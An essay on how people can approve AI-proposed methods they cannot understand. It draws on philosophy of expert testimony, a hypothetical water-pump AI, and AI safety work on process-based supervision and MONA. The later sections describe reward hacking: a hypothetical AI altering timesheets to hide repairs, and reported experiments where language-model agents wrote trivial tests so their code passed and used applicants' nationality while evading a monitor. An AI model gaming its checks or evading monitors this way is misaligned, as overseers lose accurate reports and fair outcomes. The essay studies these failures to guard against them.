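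Many complaints were about reading the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". From a Lean proof of that result, he could learn that it was true but not why. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a science centred on human understanding, and that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared its statement. But Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release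 began "a new era" for mathematics.

Formal checking can also correct errors that human readers missed. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which, in Quanta Magazine's words, "no human had fully understood". Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Those papers had passed the kind of reading that Tymoczko wanted, though no one person had read them all.

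### How a test differs from a proof

Unlike a proof, which covers every case its statement mentions, a test covers only the cases somebody tries. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 to any larger number, at least half have an odd number of prime factors (8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has three, while 1 has none, which counts as even). A computer could check this for the first 900 million numbers without finding an exception, but the conjecture fails at 906,150,257.

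Joan's simulation is a test. Suppose that she ran it 10,000 times, each time drawing random failures among the 240 pumps over a 90-day quarter, and that the crew had serviced every pump just before day 1. The 30 most worn pumps break down if they go 120 days without service. The old order brought the crew to them around day 60, but the new one puts them off until day 135. In every run they are still working when the simulation stops on day 90. The new order passes because, in the simulation, it cuts the hours by a fifth without increasing breakdowns. In the real network, the 30 pumps break down on day 120, before the crew reaches them.

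If Joan ran the simulation a million times, she would learn more about the first 90 days but nothing about day 120. A formal proof would have the same limit. She could write the simulation's rules in Lean and prove that, for every possible pattern of failures in the quarter, the new order takes fewer hours than the old one and allows no more breakdowns. That would be far stronger than any number of runs because it would cover every pattern, but the pumps would still break down in the fourth month. With a proof, a tester can be sure she hasn't missed a case, but she may still have asked the wrong question.

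### Whether checking is a kind of trust

Checking always includes some trust, as understanding does. Joan relies on her simulation, a mathematician who uses Lean relies on its kernel, and both rely on a specification, the exact description of what counts as success. But unlike the AI that Martin trusts, Joan's simulation had no part in proposing the order and could have led her to reject it. She would still have reason to approve it even if the AI's supplier turned out to be dishonest. That seems enough to make checking a separate ground for approval, despite Tymoczko's comparison with Simon.

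Checking is no longer an alternative to trust if the proposer also controls the check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for an earlier release of ten results in August 2026, the same model found the arguments and wrote the Lean proofs. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because the kernel checks them whoever wrote them. But if the model also writes the statements and definitions and nobody reads them, people are trusting the AI about what it has proved. Similarly, if the AI's supplier had sent Joan the simulation along with the order, she would have run a test but still be approving on trust.

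### What checking can approve

Checking works best when someone can write the goal down exactly. For example, a program that sorts a list must return the same entries in ascending order. An overseer could approve a sorting method that nobody understands if she had a formal proof that it always does this. She would still have to read the goal carefully, because if it left out "the same entries", a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

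An exact goal may also differ slightly from what people want. OpenAI's October release includes a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps, where the school method takes about n³. These figures describe how the work grows as n increases without limit. Engineers want a program that runs faster on tables of the size they use, and thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster.

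A goal can be exact and still be infeasible to check. "Move 37 wins whatever Lee Sedol replies" is an exact statement, but there are far too many possible continuations for any computer to check, and the game in Seoul tested just one.

"Take good care of the network" is not exact, so Joan can't check it, but she can check parts of it. "No pump goes more than 60 days without service" is exact, and a computer could compare it with the AI's whole schedule in a second. The order that left the worn pumps until day 135 would fail this check, if somebody at the utility had thought to ask for it. Ruth, who knows how pumps wear out, is more likely to think of it than Joan.

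## Approval on trust: when relying on a source is justified

Martin relies on the AI's record of 40 good proposals. He has neither Ruth's knowledge of pumps nor a simulation like Joan's. Most people are in his position on most questions, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that they would usually be worse off if they tried to judge for themselves.

### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into a few of these beliefs, but he has too many to check them all. Some are beyond his ability to check. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he doubts that he could follow the case for relativity.

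He thinks it is rational to believe these things anyway. If an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layman has good reasons to think that she has them, then the layman has good reasons for the belief too, even if he couldn't understand hers. The layman needs only grounds for thinking that she carried out the necessary inquiry. Anyone who denies this has to accept that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more.

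Hardwig also concludes, more harshly, that once a layman recognises someone as an expert, he shouldn't make up his own mind on the matter, even after reading up on it. He may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are good, so he may have to drop an objection that still seems right to him. Scientists defer to each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper whose 99 authors worked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

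A layman may still refuse to defer if he suspects that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for her colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments. Martin can't test anything, so he has more reason than Ruth to ask what the AI's training rewarded.

Martin should also ask what the AI's evidence supports. Hardwig holds that when people rely on one another in a chain, someone at the end must have the evidence. An AI that learned by trial and error has the results of its trials as evidence. If the utility scored those trials by logged hours, they can give Martin good reason to believe that the order lowers logged hours, but no reason to believe that the seals will hold.

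### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

Hardwig's layman has reasons to think the expert knows what she is talking about. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs such reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main camps. Reductionists think that a hearer may believe a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think her reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately come from other people's testimony. Some reductionists ask for reasons to think people in general tell the truth. Their critics reply that the hearer would have to check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, and would end up going in a circle or on forever. Other reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. But a three-year-old hardly has such reasons to believe her parents, and neither does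 a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel.

Anti-reductionists, also called non-reductionists, think a hearer has a right to believe what people tell him unless he has reason to doubt it. They trace this view to Thomas Reid, who thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Critics of anti-reductionism think it makes people gullible. If someone found a notebook dropped by aliens that seemed to report, in English, that tigers had eaten the aliens' friends, he would have no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to say he was entitled to believe it.

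The two camps give nearly the same advice about an AI that proposes new methods. Reid's dispositions belong to human beings, and training an AI for reward doesn't by itself give it a disposition to tell the truth. Even an overseer who extends the usual presumption to the AI has to drop it when he has a reason for doubt, and learning that the AI was pursuing an imperfect reward gives him one. After that he needs positive reasons to rely on the AI. Goldman (2001) gives a similar example in *Experts*. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed has some right to believe someone who describes the passing traffic, but he loses that right when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

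An overseer can have these reasons without being able to list them. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, treats trust as a disposition to believe a source without working through an inference each time. He argues that this can justify a belief if the person discriminates between sources and would respond to evidence against them. Martin meets this standard if he would have stopped approving when the AI's proposals began to go wrong, but not if he would have approved any list that carried the supplier's logo.

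### Whether a recommendation is evidence

Hardwig thought that a layman's reasons for believing an expert show that she knows what she is talking about but are not evidence for what she says. The case for her claim does not get stronger when the layman hears about her evidence.

Few philosophers have followed Hardwig here. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, proposes that a good reason to think that an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, thinks that Hardwig's idea of evidence is unnecessarily narrow. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, points out a conflict within Hardwig's view. Scientists take most of what they know from other scientists, as the 99 authors did. If testimony were not evidence, an expert who tells a layman something would often have no evidence for it herself, and the layman would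 be wrong to think she had any.

Moretti also gives an argument from probability. He counts something as evidence for a claim if learning it should make a person more confident of the claim. Let E be the statement that the expert asserts H, and let K be the statement that she has strong evidence for H. Learning E makes K more probable, and learning K makes H more probable. That isn't enough to show that E makes H more probable, but Moretti uses a theorem under which it is enough if two further conditions hold:

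- P(H given E and K) ≥ P(H given K)
- P(H given E and not K) ≥ P(H given not K)

In words, once the hearer knows whether the expert has strong evidence, her asserting H should not in itself count against H. Moretti thinks both conditions hold for ordinary experts in mathematics and natural science. He leaves out the social sciences, where a famous economist who predicts that the stock market will fall may cause it to fall.

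The second condition can fail for an AI. Suppose Martin learns that the AI has no good evidence that the new order takes proper care of the pumps. If a human engineer had recommended the order on a hunch, her recommendation would be no evidence either way. But the AI proposed the order because something about it scored well, and if that something was not good maintenance, it may have been a reward hack. The recommendation then counts against the order, and the theorem no longer guarantees that this AI's recommendations are evidence in favour. They may still be, depending on how often the AI recommends good methods and how often bad ones.

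### How much a recommendation is worth

The most generous way to trust a source is to adopt its degree of confidence as one's own. Philosophers call this the expert principle. If H is the claim that a method is sound, it reads

P(H given that the source's credence in H is x) = x,

where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An overseer who treats the AI as an expert in this sense becomes 70% confident in a method when she learns only that the AI gives it 0.7. This makes sense if the source is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the methods it rates at 0.7 are in fact sound. Calibration doesn't make a source useful, though. If half of all proposed methods are sound, a source that gives every one of them 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone.

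Many sources give no number and simply recommend a method or don't. Bayes' theorem then says how far the overseer's confidence should move. Suppose she starts at 0.5, and the source recommends 90% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones. After a recommendation, her probability that the method is sound should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If the source recommends 90% of sound methods and also 90% of unsound ones, the result is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, the probability she started with. Its recommendation then gives her no information about whether a method is sound, even though it recommends nearly every sound method. How much a recommendation should change her confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

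Her initial confidence in the method also matters. If she thinks that only one in ten methods of this unfamiliar kind is sound, the better source's recommendation raises her confidence to 0.09 / 0.27, or about 0.33, and she should still not approve the method.

Martin's 40 successes don't show whether the AI can tell good orders from bad ones. Suppose that 98% of the possible orders for this utility are harmless and save a little time. Then 40 orders picked at random would have a 45% chance of all succeeding, since 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. Martin would also have to know how often the AI recommends bad orders. He could test this by giving it some orders that the utility already regrets and seeing whether it recommends them.

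### What a novice can learn about an expert

A layman seldom has numbers like these. Goldman asks how a layman could still choose sensibly between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their past records. He was writing about human experts, and an overseer can't use all five in the same way for an AI.

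A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support her conclusion, but Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how she argues. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. Training chatbots on users' ratings rewards manner, among other things, so an overseer should give almost no weight to how fluently an AI defends its method. The AI's replies to objections deserve more weight if someone like Ruth raises the objections and judges the replies.

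Agreement helps only if the second source could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with the same kind of ratio. If X and Y stand for two sources' recommendations of a method, and H says that it is sound, the overseer should multiply her odds by

[P(X given H) / P(X given not H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not H)].

If Y is a guru's disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a follower who agrees with X only 80% of the time, provided he is just as likely to agree when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. One recommendation from the better source above raised the overseer's confidence from 0.5 to 0.82. A second, fully independent source of the same quality would raise it to about 0.95, while a copy of the first would leave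 it at 0.82.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Worsnip reports Jennifer Lackey's point that real experts are never mere reflectors, since they check some of one another's work. That is a fair reply about scientists, but copies of one program are much closer to Goldman's disciples. An overseer who asks the same AI the same question ten times may catch chance errors, but she won't catch a mistake it makes every time. Asking two AIs from different suppliers is better, but they may well make the same mistakes if both learned from the same repair logs and the same kind of reward.

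Credentials are useful for judging whether to trust doctors and engineers because, as Goldman explains, the people who award them check that trainees have mastered the methods and facts that the field regards as fundamental. An AI might pass all of those examinations, but the overseer wants to know about a method that is new to the field, and the examiners have never assessed anyone on it.

Interests are easier for an outsider to spot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But the supplier has an economic interest, and the reward in training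 can bias an AI much as a fee can bias a witness. The utility can't look up what a consultant secretly wants, but whoever chose the AI's reward can be made to disclose it. This disclosure settles less than it seems to, because the AI may have learned to pursue something different from what its designers wrote down.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. But a novice would need to know the right answers to count how many the expert got right, and if he knew them he wouldn't need the expert. Goldman answers that a question can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy at another. Only astronomers can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one.

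In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen extends this to practical skills. He can tell that a mechanic has fixed his car without knowing about engines, because the car wouldn't start before and now it does. In other fields only an expert can recognise success. Nguyen can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanical nonsense. Sometimes he can check the experts in such a field indirectly. For example, he can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. If such a field has no link of this kind, he calls it a cognitive island. A person with poor judgement there will tend to choose bad experts, who make his judgement worse.

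Pump maintenance looks more like car repair than number theory, because anybody can count hours and breakdowns. The hours are known at the end of the quarter, but a breakdown may come a month later. If Martin counted each of the 40 proposals as a success when the quarterly figures came in, he judged them too early, like someone who checks the prediction in Goldman's eclipse example before the predicted date.

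### What forty successes support

Suppose, though, that Martin waited long enough, that all 40 proposals really were successes, and that they were independent. He can then work out how high the AI's failure rate might still be. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of 40 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%. At any higher failure rate, 40 straight successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so statisticians call 7.2% the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but Martin can't learn that from 40 cases.

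| Independent successes, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the AI has had no failures, dividing 3 by its number of successes gives a rough upper bound on its failure rate. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes without a failure, and a single failure raises that to about 4,700. At 40 proposals a year, 3,000 would take 75 years. A 7% bound may be good enough if a bad order costs the utility some overtime, but not if it could leave a hospital without water. In that case Martin needs a test of the order itself, because he won't live to see a long enough record.

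The bound also assumes that the successes are independent. If the 40 proposals were eight variations on each of five ideas, and an idea either works in all its variations or in none, Martin has seen only five independent successes and the bound is 45%.

For a new method, the assumption most likely to fail is that the next case resembles the past ones. The calculation treats every proposal as a random draw from the same population, which is reasonable if the AI's 41st proposal, like the others, makes a small change to a route the crew already knows. The haphazard order is a different kind of proposal. If only two of the 40 proposals departed that far from normal practice, then only those two give Martin much evidence about this one, and his bound is 78%. An overseer asked to approve something no human has ever done will often have no relevant record to rely on.

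People need some knowledge of the subject to decide which past cases are relevant. Ruth might say that the 40 earlier orders also worked by sparing the crew unnecessary visits, so they are relevant to the new one. Or she might notice that every earlier order scheduled a visit to each pump at least once a quarter and the new one doesn't, so none of the 40 shows what happens to a pump after day 90. Martin could take her word for either judgment, but he can't find it in the record. AlphaGo's record was easier to apply to a strange move, because the rules of Go decide the winner in the same way whatever the moves are.

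### Whether trust should replace one's own reasons

Suppose a source has passed all these tests and an overseer still has her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski thinks the overseer should set that opinion aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Zagzebski's view that an authority's testimony is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. On the rival total evidence view, the overseer should give the authority's verdict a lot of weight but consider it together with everything else she knows.

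The main argument for preemption, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if the authority is right more often than you are, departing from its verdicts will on average make you less accurate. Suppose Ruth correctly judges whether an order is sound 80% of the time and the AI does so 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 orders, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If Ruth always follows the AI, she is right 95% of the time. If she keeps to her own judgment in half of the disagreements, she is right 87.5% of the time.

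A defender of total evidence can accept all of this. If Ruth weighed her opinion properly against the AI's, she would still side with it in each of these disagreements, so she would do no worse by weighing. She would also know which orders to send to Joan for a test. When she and the AI agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%, but when they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is about 83%. If she set her own opinion aside, as preemption requires, both kinds of order would look 95% safe to her.

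Preemptionists answer, as Worsnip describes their defence, that people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement, so those who try to give it a little weight will give it too much and would do better to give it none. He finds this advice most plausible for people who are outright incompetent to assess the evidence, such as someone with no training who tries to read climate data. Below some level of competence, a person's own judgement can only make the result worse.

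Lackey argues that a hearer who had set aside all her own reasons couldn't object even if an expert said something obviously absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection is stronger against deferring to one expert than to a broad consensus, since it is hard to imagine most experts agreeing on an absurdity. An AI and its copies amount to one expert, so the objection should apply in full to deferring to them. But a good new method can also look absurd. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake.

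The disagreement can be put in terms of the expert principle. Let R be Ruth's own reasons. Preemption amounts to the stronger claim that

P(H given that the source's credence is x, and given R) = x,

so that her reasons make no difference once she knows what the source thinks. This is true if the AI has already taken R into account and used it at least as well as she would have. It can be false if R is something that the AI never had. For example, suppose the AI is always right except about orders where the seals matter, which make up a tenth of the total, and that it is right about half of those. Its overall record is still 95%. Ruth, who is right about 80% of the seal cases, can reach 98% by following the AI everywhere else and her own judgement there. She can do so only because she knows which cases involve seals.

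### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

Lange applies this dispute to AI systems that reliably outperform people in some field, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. He argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger for these systems. Any authority can overlook something that a layman knows, but people are more likely to assume that a highly accurate AI has already considered it. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and an AI gives them fewer warning signs because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts an AI's diagnosis may be left with no reasons, because the AI may not give any. The last two points apply more to a program that reads scans than to a chatbot, which will express doubts and give reasons on request. An overseer of a chatbot instead has to find out whether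 those doubts and reasons mean anything.

His own proposal is a version of the total evidence view. A user should defer to an established AI authority by default, but should withhold or reconsider if any of the following is true:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
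4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange expects this to keep human experts in practice, since they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. He also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. Medical imaging programs come close if they have a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation, and if doctors can question odd results.

Martin probably couldn't get past the rule about domains. The AI has shown that it can improve routes of a familiar kind, but asking whether that domain includes the haphazard order is the same as asking whether the order resembles the 40 successes. An overseer can read "domain" so narrowly that they never defer on a new method, or so broadly that it covers every new method, and Lange's rule doesn't say where to draw the line.

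The rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. Lange defines total evidence as adding the AI's verdict to one's own reasons, but his procedure offers only a choice between deferring and not deferring, with no weighing in between. Some preemptionists, such as Constantin and Grundmann, accept that a person should stop deferring when she has evidence against the source's credibility. They could probably also accept the conditions about domain, bias and disagreement, which all concern how far to trust the source. Only the condition about independent reasons takes the overseer's own view of the method into account.

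Martin can hardly ever use it. He needs a reason that bears on the order and grounds for thinking that the AI didn't consider it, but he has no view about pumps and can't see what the AI considered. Lange suggests putting the neglected reason to the AI and asking for a new assessment. If Martin did this, the AI might reply that it had already allowed for the point. He would have to take its word for that, and if it would give the same reply either way, the reply is no better evidence than a recommendation from a source that recommends 90% of everything.

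A little understanding can lead to a worse decision. In the second district, Peter would think the AI had overlooked the wiring, so Lange's rule would let him reject a good order. The professionals watching Move 37 also had a reason to doubt it, because it broke a convention. But AlphaGo had learned from games in which experts followed that convention, so their reason was not one that AlphaGo lacked.

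An overseer can have one sort of independent reason without understanding why the method works. A crew member who has never seen the wiring plan may know from experience that seals start to leak if nobody checks them for four months. If he finds a pump on the AI's list that goes 135 days without a visit, he can ask for a change. His reason concerns what the order does to that pump, so he doesn't need to know why the order saves hours. He can see that the order doesn't protect the seals, though he can't be sure that the AI ignored them.

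This works because the order is a list that anyone can read. If the AI instead adjusted the speed of every pump from second to second, the crew member would know just as much about seals but would have no list to compare that knowledge with.

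## How approval is used in training, and what the safety argument asks of it

Ruth, Martin and Joan each gave one verdict on one pump order. An overseer who approves an order during training also influences what sort of order the AI proposes next.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested building AI systems around this kind of judgement. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions, usually picks the action it expects to have the best results. Christiano's approval-directed agent instead picks the action its overseer would rate most highly. At the utility, such an agent would send the crew to a pump because Ruth would approve of the visit. The state of the network next year would affect its choice only to the extent that Ruth had considered it.

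Later writers who credit Christiano have used the name "process-based supervision" for two proposals that differ considerably in how much of the AI's work the overseer needs to see.

### Ought's version and Karnofsky's version

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote one of them for Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based and want their own to be close to the process-based end. They write that process-based systems are built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning ...". They credit the ideas mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who led the experiments with grade-school word problems.

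If the utility followed Ought, it would break the planning of the crew's visits into small tasks. One part of the system might list the failed pumps, another might match the list with the wiring plan, and another might draw up the route. Ruth would have to understand how the parts combine to produce an order of visits and be able to judge each part's output. She would never be given a haphazard-looking order with no explanation.

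Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks for much less visibility. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who misread him at first, explains the approach in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. Byrnes's example is a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out, and then thinks about the next one. From time to time people pick a printout at random, work out carefully how good the proposal is, and use their verdict to train the AI. The AI may think for five hours before proposing a single email, and nobody has to see any of that thinking, as long as the AI has no internet access or contact with people during those hours.

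Karnofsky restricts the training signal, which must never pass through a period in which the AI acts in the world and the consequences play out. Suppose the AI emails a supplier, and the supplier offers a discount. The developers may reward the AI for proposing an email that looked sensible, but not because the discount arrived. Whenever they adjust the AI after judging a step, they treat everything it did earlier as fixed. Without this rule, an AI that happened to pick up money or influence along the way would do better on later steps, and training would teach it to pick up more.

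Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes, whenever she writes an email, that the world will end just before it goes out, and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. The world doesn't end, but she believes the same about the next email. Even a lazy or selfish employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one cares about the effects of her email only insofar as her boss can foresee them.

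Ought's version needs an overseer who can follow the reasoning that produced a step, while Karnofsky's needs one who can judge the step itself in advance, without seeing the reasoning or the results. Ruth did something similar when she approved the pump order, since she worked out why it would save hours without learning why the AI had chosen it. But a step in the middle of a long project may make sense only to someone who knows everything that came before. Byrnes thinks an auditor might have to redo most of the project to judge such a step properly.

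Byrnes also objected to the name, because the printouts show the auditors what the AI proposes to do but may show them nothing about what went on during the five hours. He calls it a hope, not a plan, that the process on paper is the only one that matters. But he accepts that Karnofsky's rule stops training from reinforcing whatever power an AI happens to gain in the world. This follows from where the signal goes, so it holds even if the auditors never learn what the AI was thinking.

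### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA, which turns a rule like Karnofsky's into a formula, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target and make that target precise enough to test.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to pick the action with the highest expected value of

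r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action can therefore earn credit for anything it makes possible later.

Myopic optimisation sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁. An agent trained like this would have little reason to prepare for anything, so MONA adds a term for approval and trains the agent to pick the action with the highest

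rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

Suppose the utility's AI works in two steps and the utility rewards it for low maintenance hours. In week 1 it can leave everything as it is, survey the pumps for wear, or change the timesheet so that repairs to old pumps count as "renewal" instead of maintenance. In week 2 it plans the crew's work. The new timesheet looks like harmless bookkeeping, but it would let the AI hide most of the repairs in week 2. The table gives invented rewards for each action, with γ = 1 for the ordinary method.

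| Action in week 1 | Reward in week 1 | Reward in week 2 | Ruth's approval | Ordinary total | Myopic total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey the pumps | −2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Change the timesheet | −1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary training favours the new timesheet. Purely myopic training favours leaving everything alone, because a survey takes time now and only helps later. Under MONA the AI does the survey, because Ruth knows it would improve the plan for week 2 by about 3 points and can't see how a new timesheet would help anyone look after pumps. This works even though she hasn't noticed the trick.

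Adding Ruth's approval to the ordinary total would not have been enough, because the survey would then score 9 and the timesheet still 11. The usual way of using step scores has the same problem, since it adds them all up and lets each step earn credit for the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also leads to high rewards later, so it can keep hacking while becoming harder to catch. By this argument, rewarding steps makes training safer only if each reward counts for its own step alone.

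They call tricks like the timesheet one multi-step reward hacking. At least two steps are needed to get the high total, and neither is enough alone. The new timesheet earns nothing in week 1, but the AI couldn't hide the repairs in week 2 without it. In single-step reward hacking, a single action that nobody would want scores well.

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching the reward after they notice bad behaviour, so they can't fix hacks they miss. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect. For the systems of early 2025 they recommend better monitoring rather than MONA, but they want developers to have MONA ready for systems whose hacks people can no longer find.

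### The spotlight

Farquhar and colleagues picture a spotlight that covers only the strategies human experts can understand, out of all those an agent might follow. AlphaGo showed that an agent trained on results will not stay inside the spotlight. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided, try to widen it. MONA is meant to keep the agent inside the spotlight without widening it. If an agent gets no reward for carrying out a plan that experts can't understand, it has no reason to learn one, even if it could work one out.

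Training, however, rewards whatever the overseer approves, while the spotlight covers whatever experts understand. These are the same only if the overseer never approves a step without understanding why it would help. Ruth gave the timesheet no approval because she saw no use in it. If she had given 3 points to any proposal from a source with a good record, the timesheet would have scored 2 and the survey only 1, and MONA would have trained the AI to change the timesheet.

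### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about incentives. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to that thing and on to something that counts towards the agent's score.

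Let a₁ be the agent's action, s₁ the state of the world that the action produces, and s₂ the state after that. Under ordinary training, every later reward counts towards the score. The path a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂ therefore gives the agent an incentive to control s₂, and longer paths do the same for every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward rᴵ₁ and the approval rᴬ₁ count, and the action affects both only through s₁. The action still affects s₂, but nothing in the score depends on s₂. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state its action produces, its immediate reward and its approval, but not over any later state or reward.

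So the AI at the utility has no incentive in week 1 to prepare a loophole for week 2, but it still has an incentive to get high approval from Ruth by any means.

The theorem is about the incentives that training creates, and a trained system could still behave differently, for example by finding a hack by accident. If the new timesheet had saved some paperwork in week 1 and earned 2 points for that, MONA would have favoured it over the survey, and the loophole would have been available in week 2. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they cannot prove myopic training rules out a whole class of hacks because of this possibility. They think it is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, since long-term hacks are hard to find by luck.

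Byrnes worries more about what the AI comes to want. An AI that is good at predicting auditors' verdicts presumably forms expectations about the future, because the auditors do. He expects it to end up with some preferences about the future too. As long as those preferences help it pass the next audit, training strengthens them. A capable AI might then act on them in a situation unlike any the auditors had covered, and the damage could be done before they corrected it. Karnofsky is more hopeful that removing the reward for gaining power solves most of the problem. Theorem 3.1 can't settle their disagreement, because both accept that the incentive is gone.

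### Three small environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings that they built to observe multi-step reward hacking. In each setting, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could influence an earlier step.

In one setting, the agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, receives a programming problem and first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. An unchanged copy of the model scores each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests together cover the problem. The agent then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code.

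After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had found the weakness. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each test was correct, and its program passed them all by returning whatever list it received. Later in training, the agent's programs just returned a constant. The first signs came earlier, when the problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

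The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, it earned less training reward but did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training could hardly have improved it. They suspect this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

The loan setting also has two steps. The agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It is not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor, which is another copy of the model, lowers its reward if the summary mentions nationality. The setting is designed so that using nationality would raise the agent's score. With ordinary training, the agent learned to use nationality without the monitor noticing. The MONA agent did not use it, and scored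 about as well as an agent can without it.

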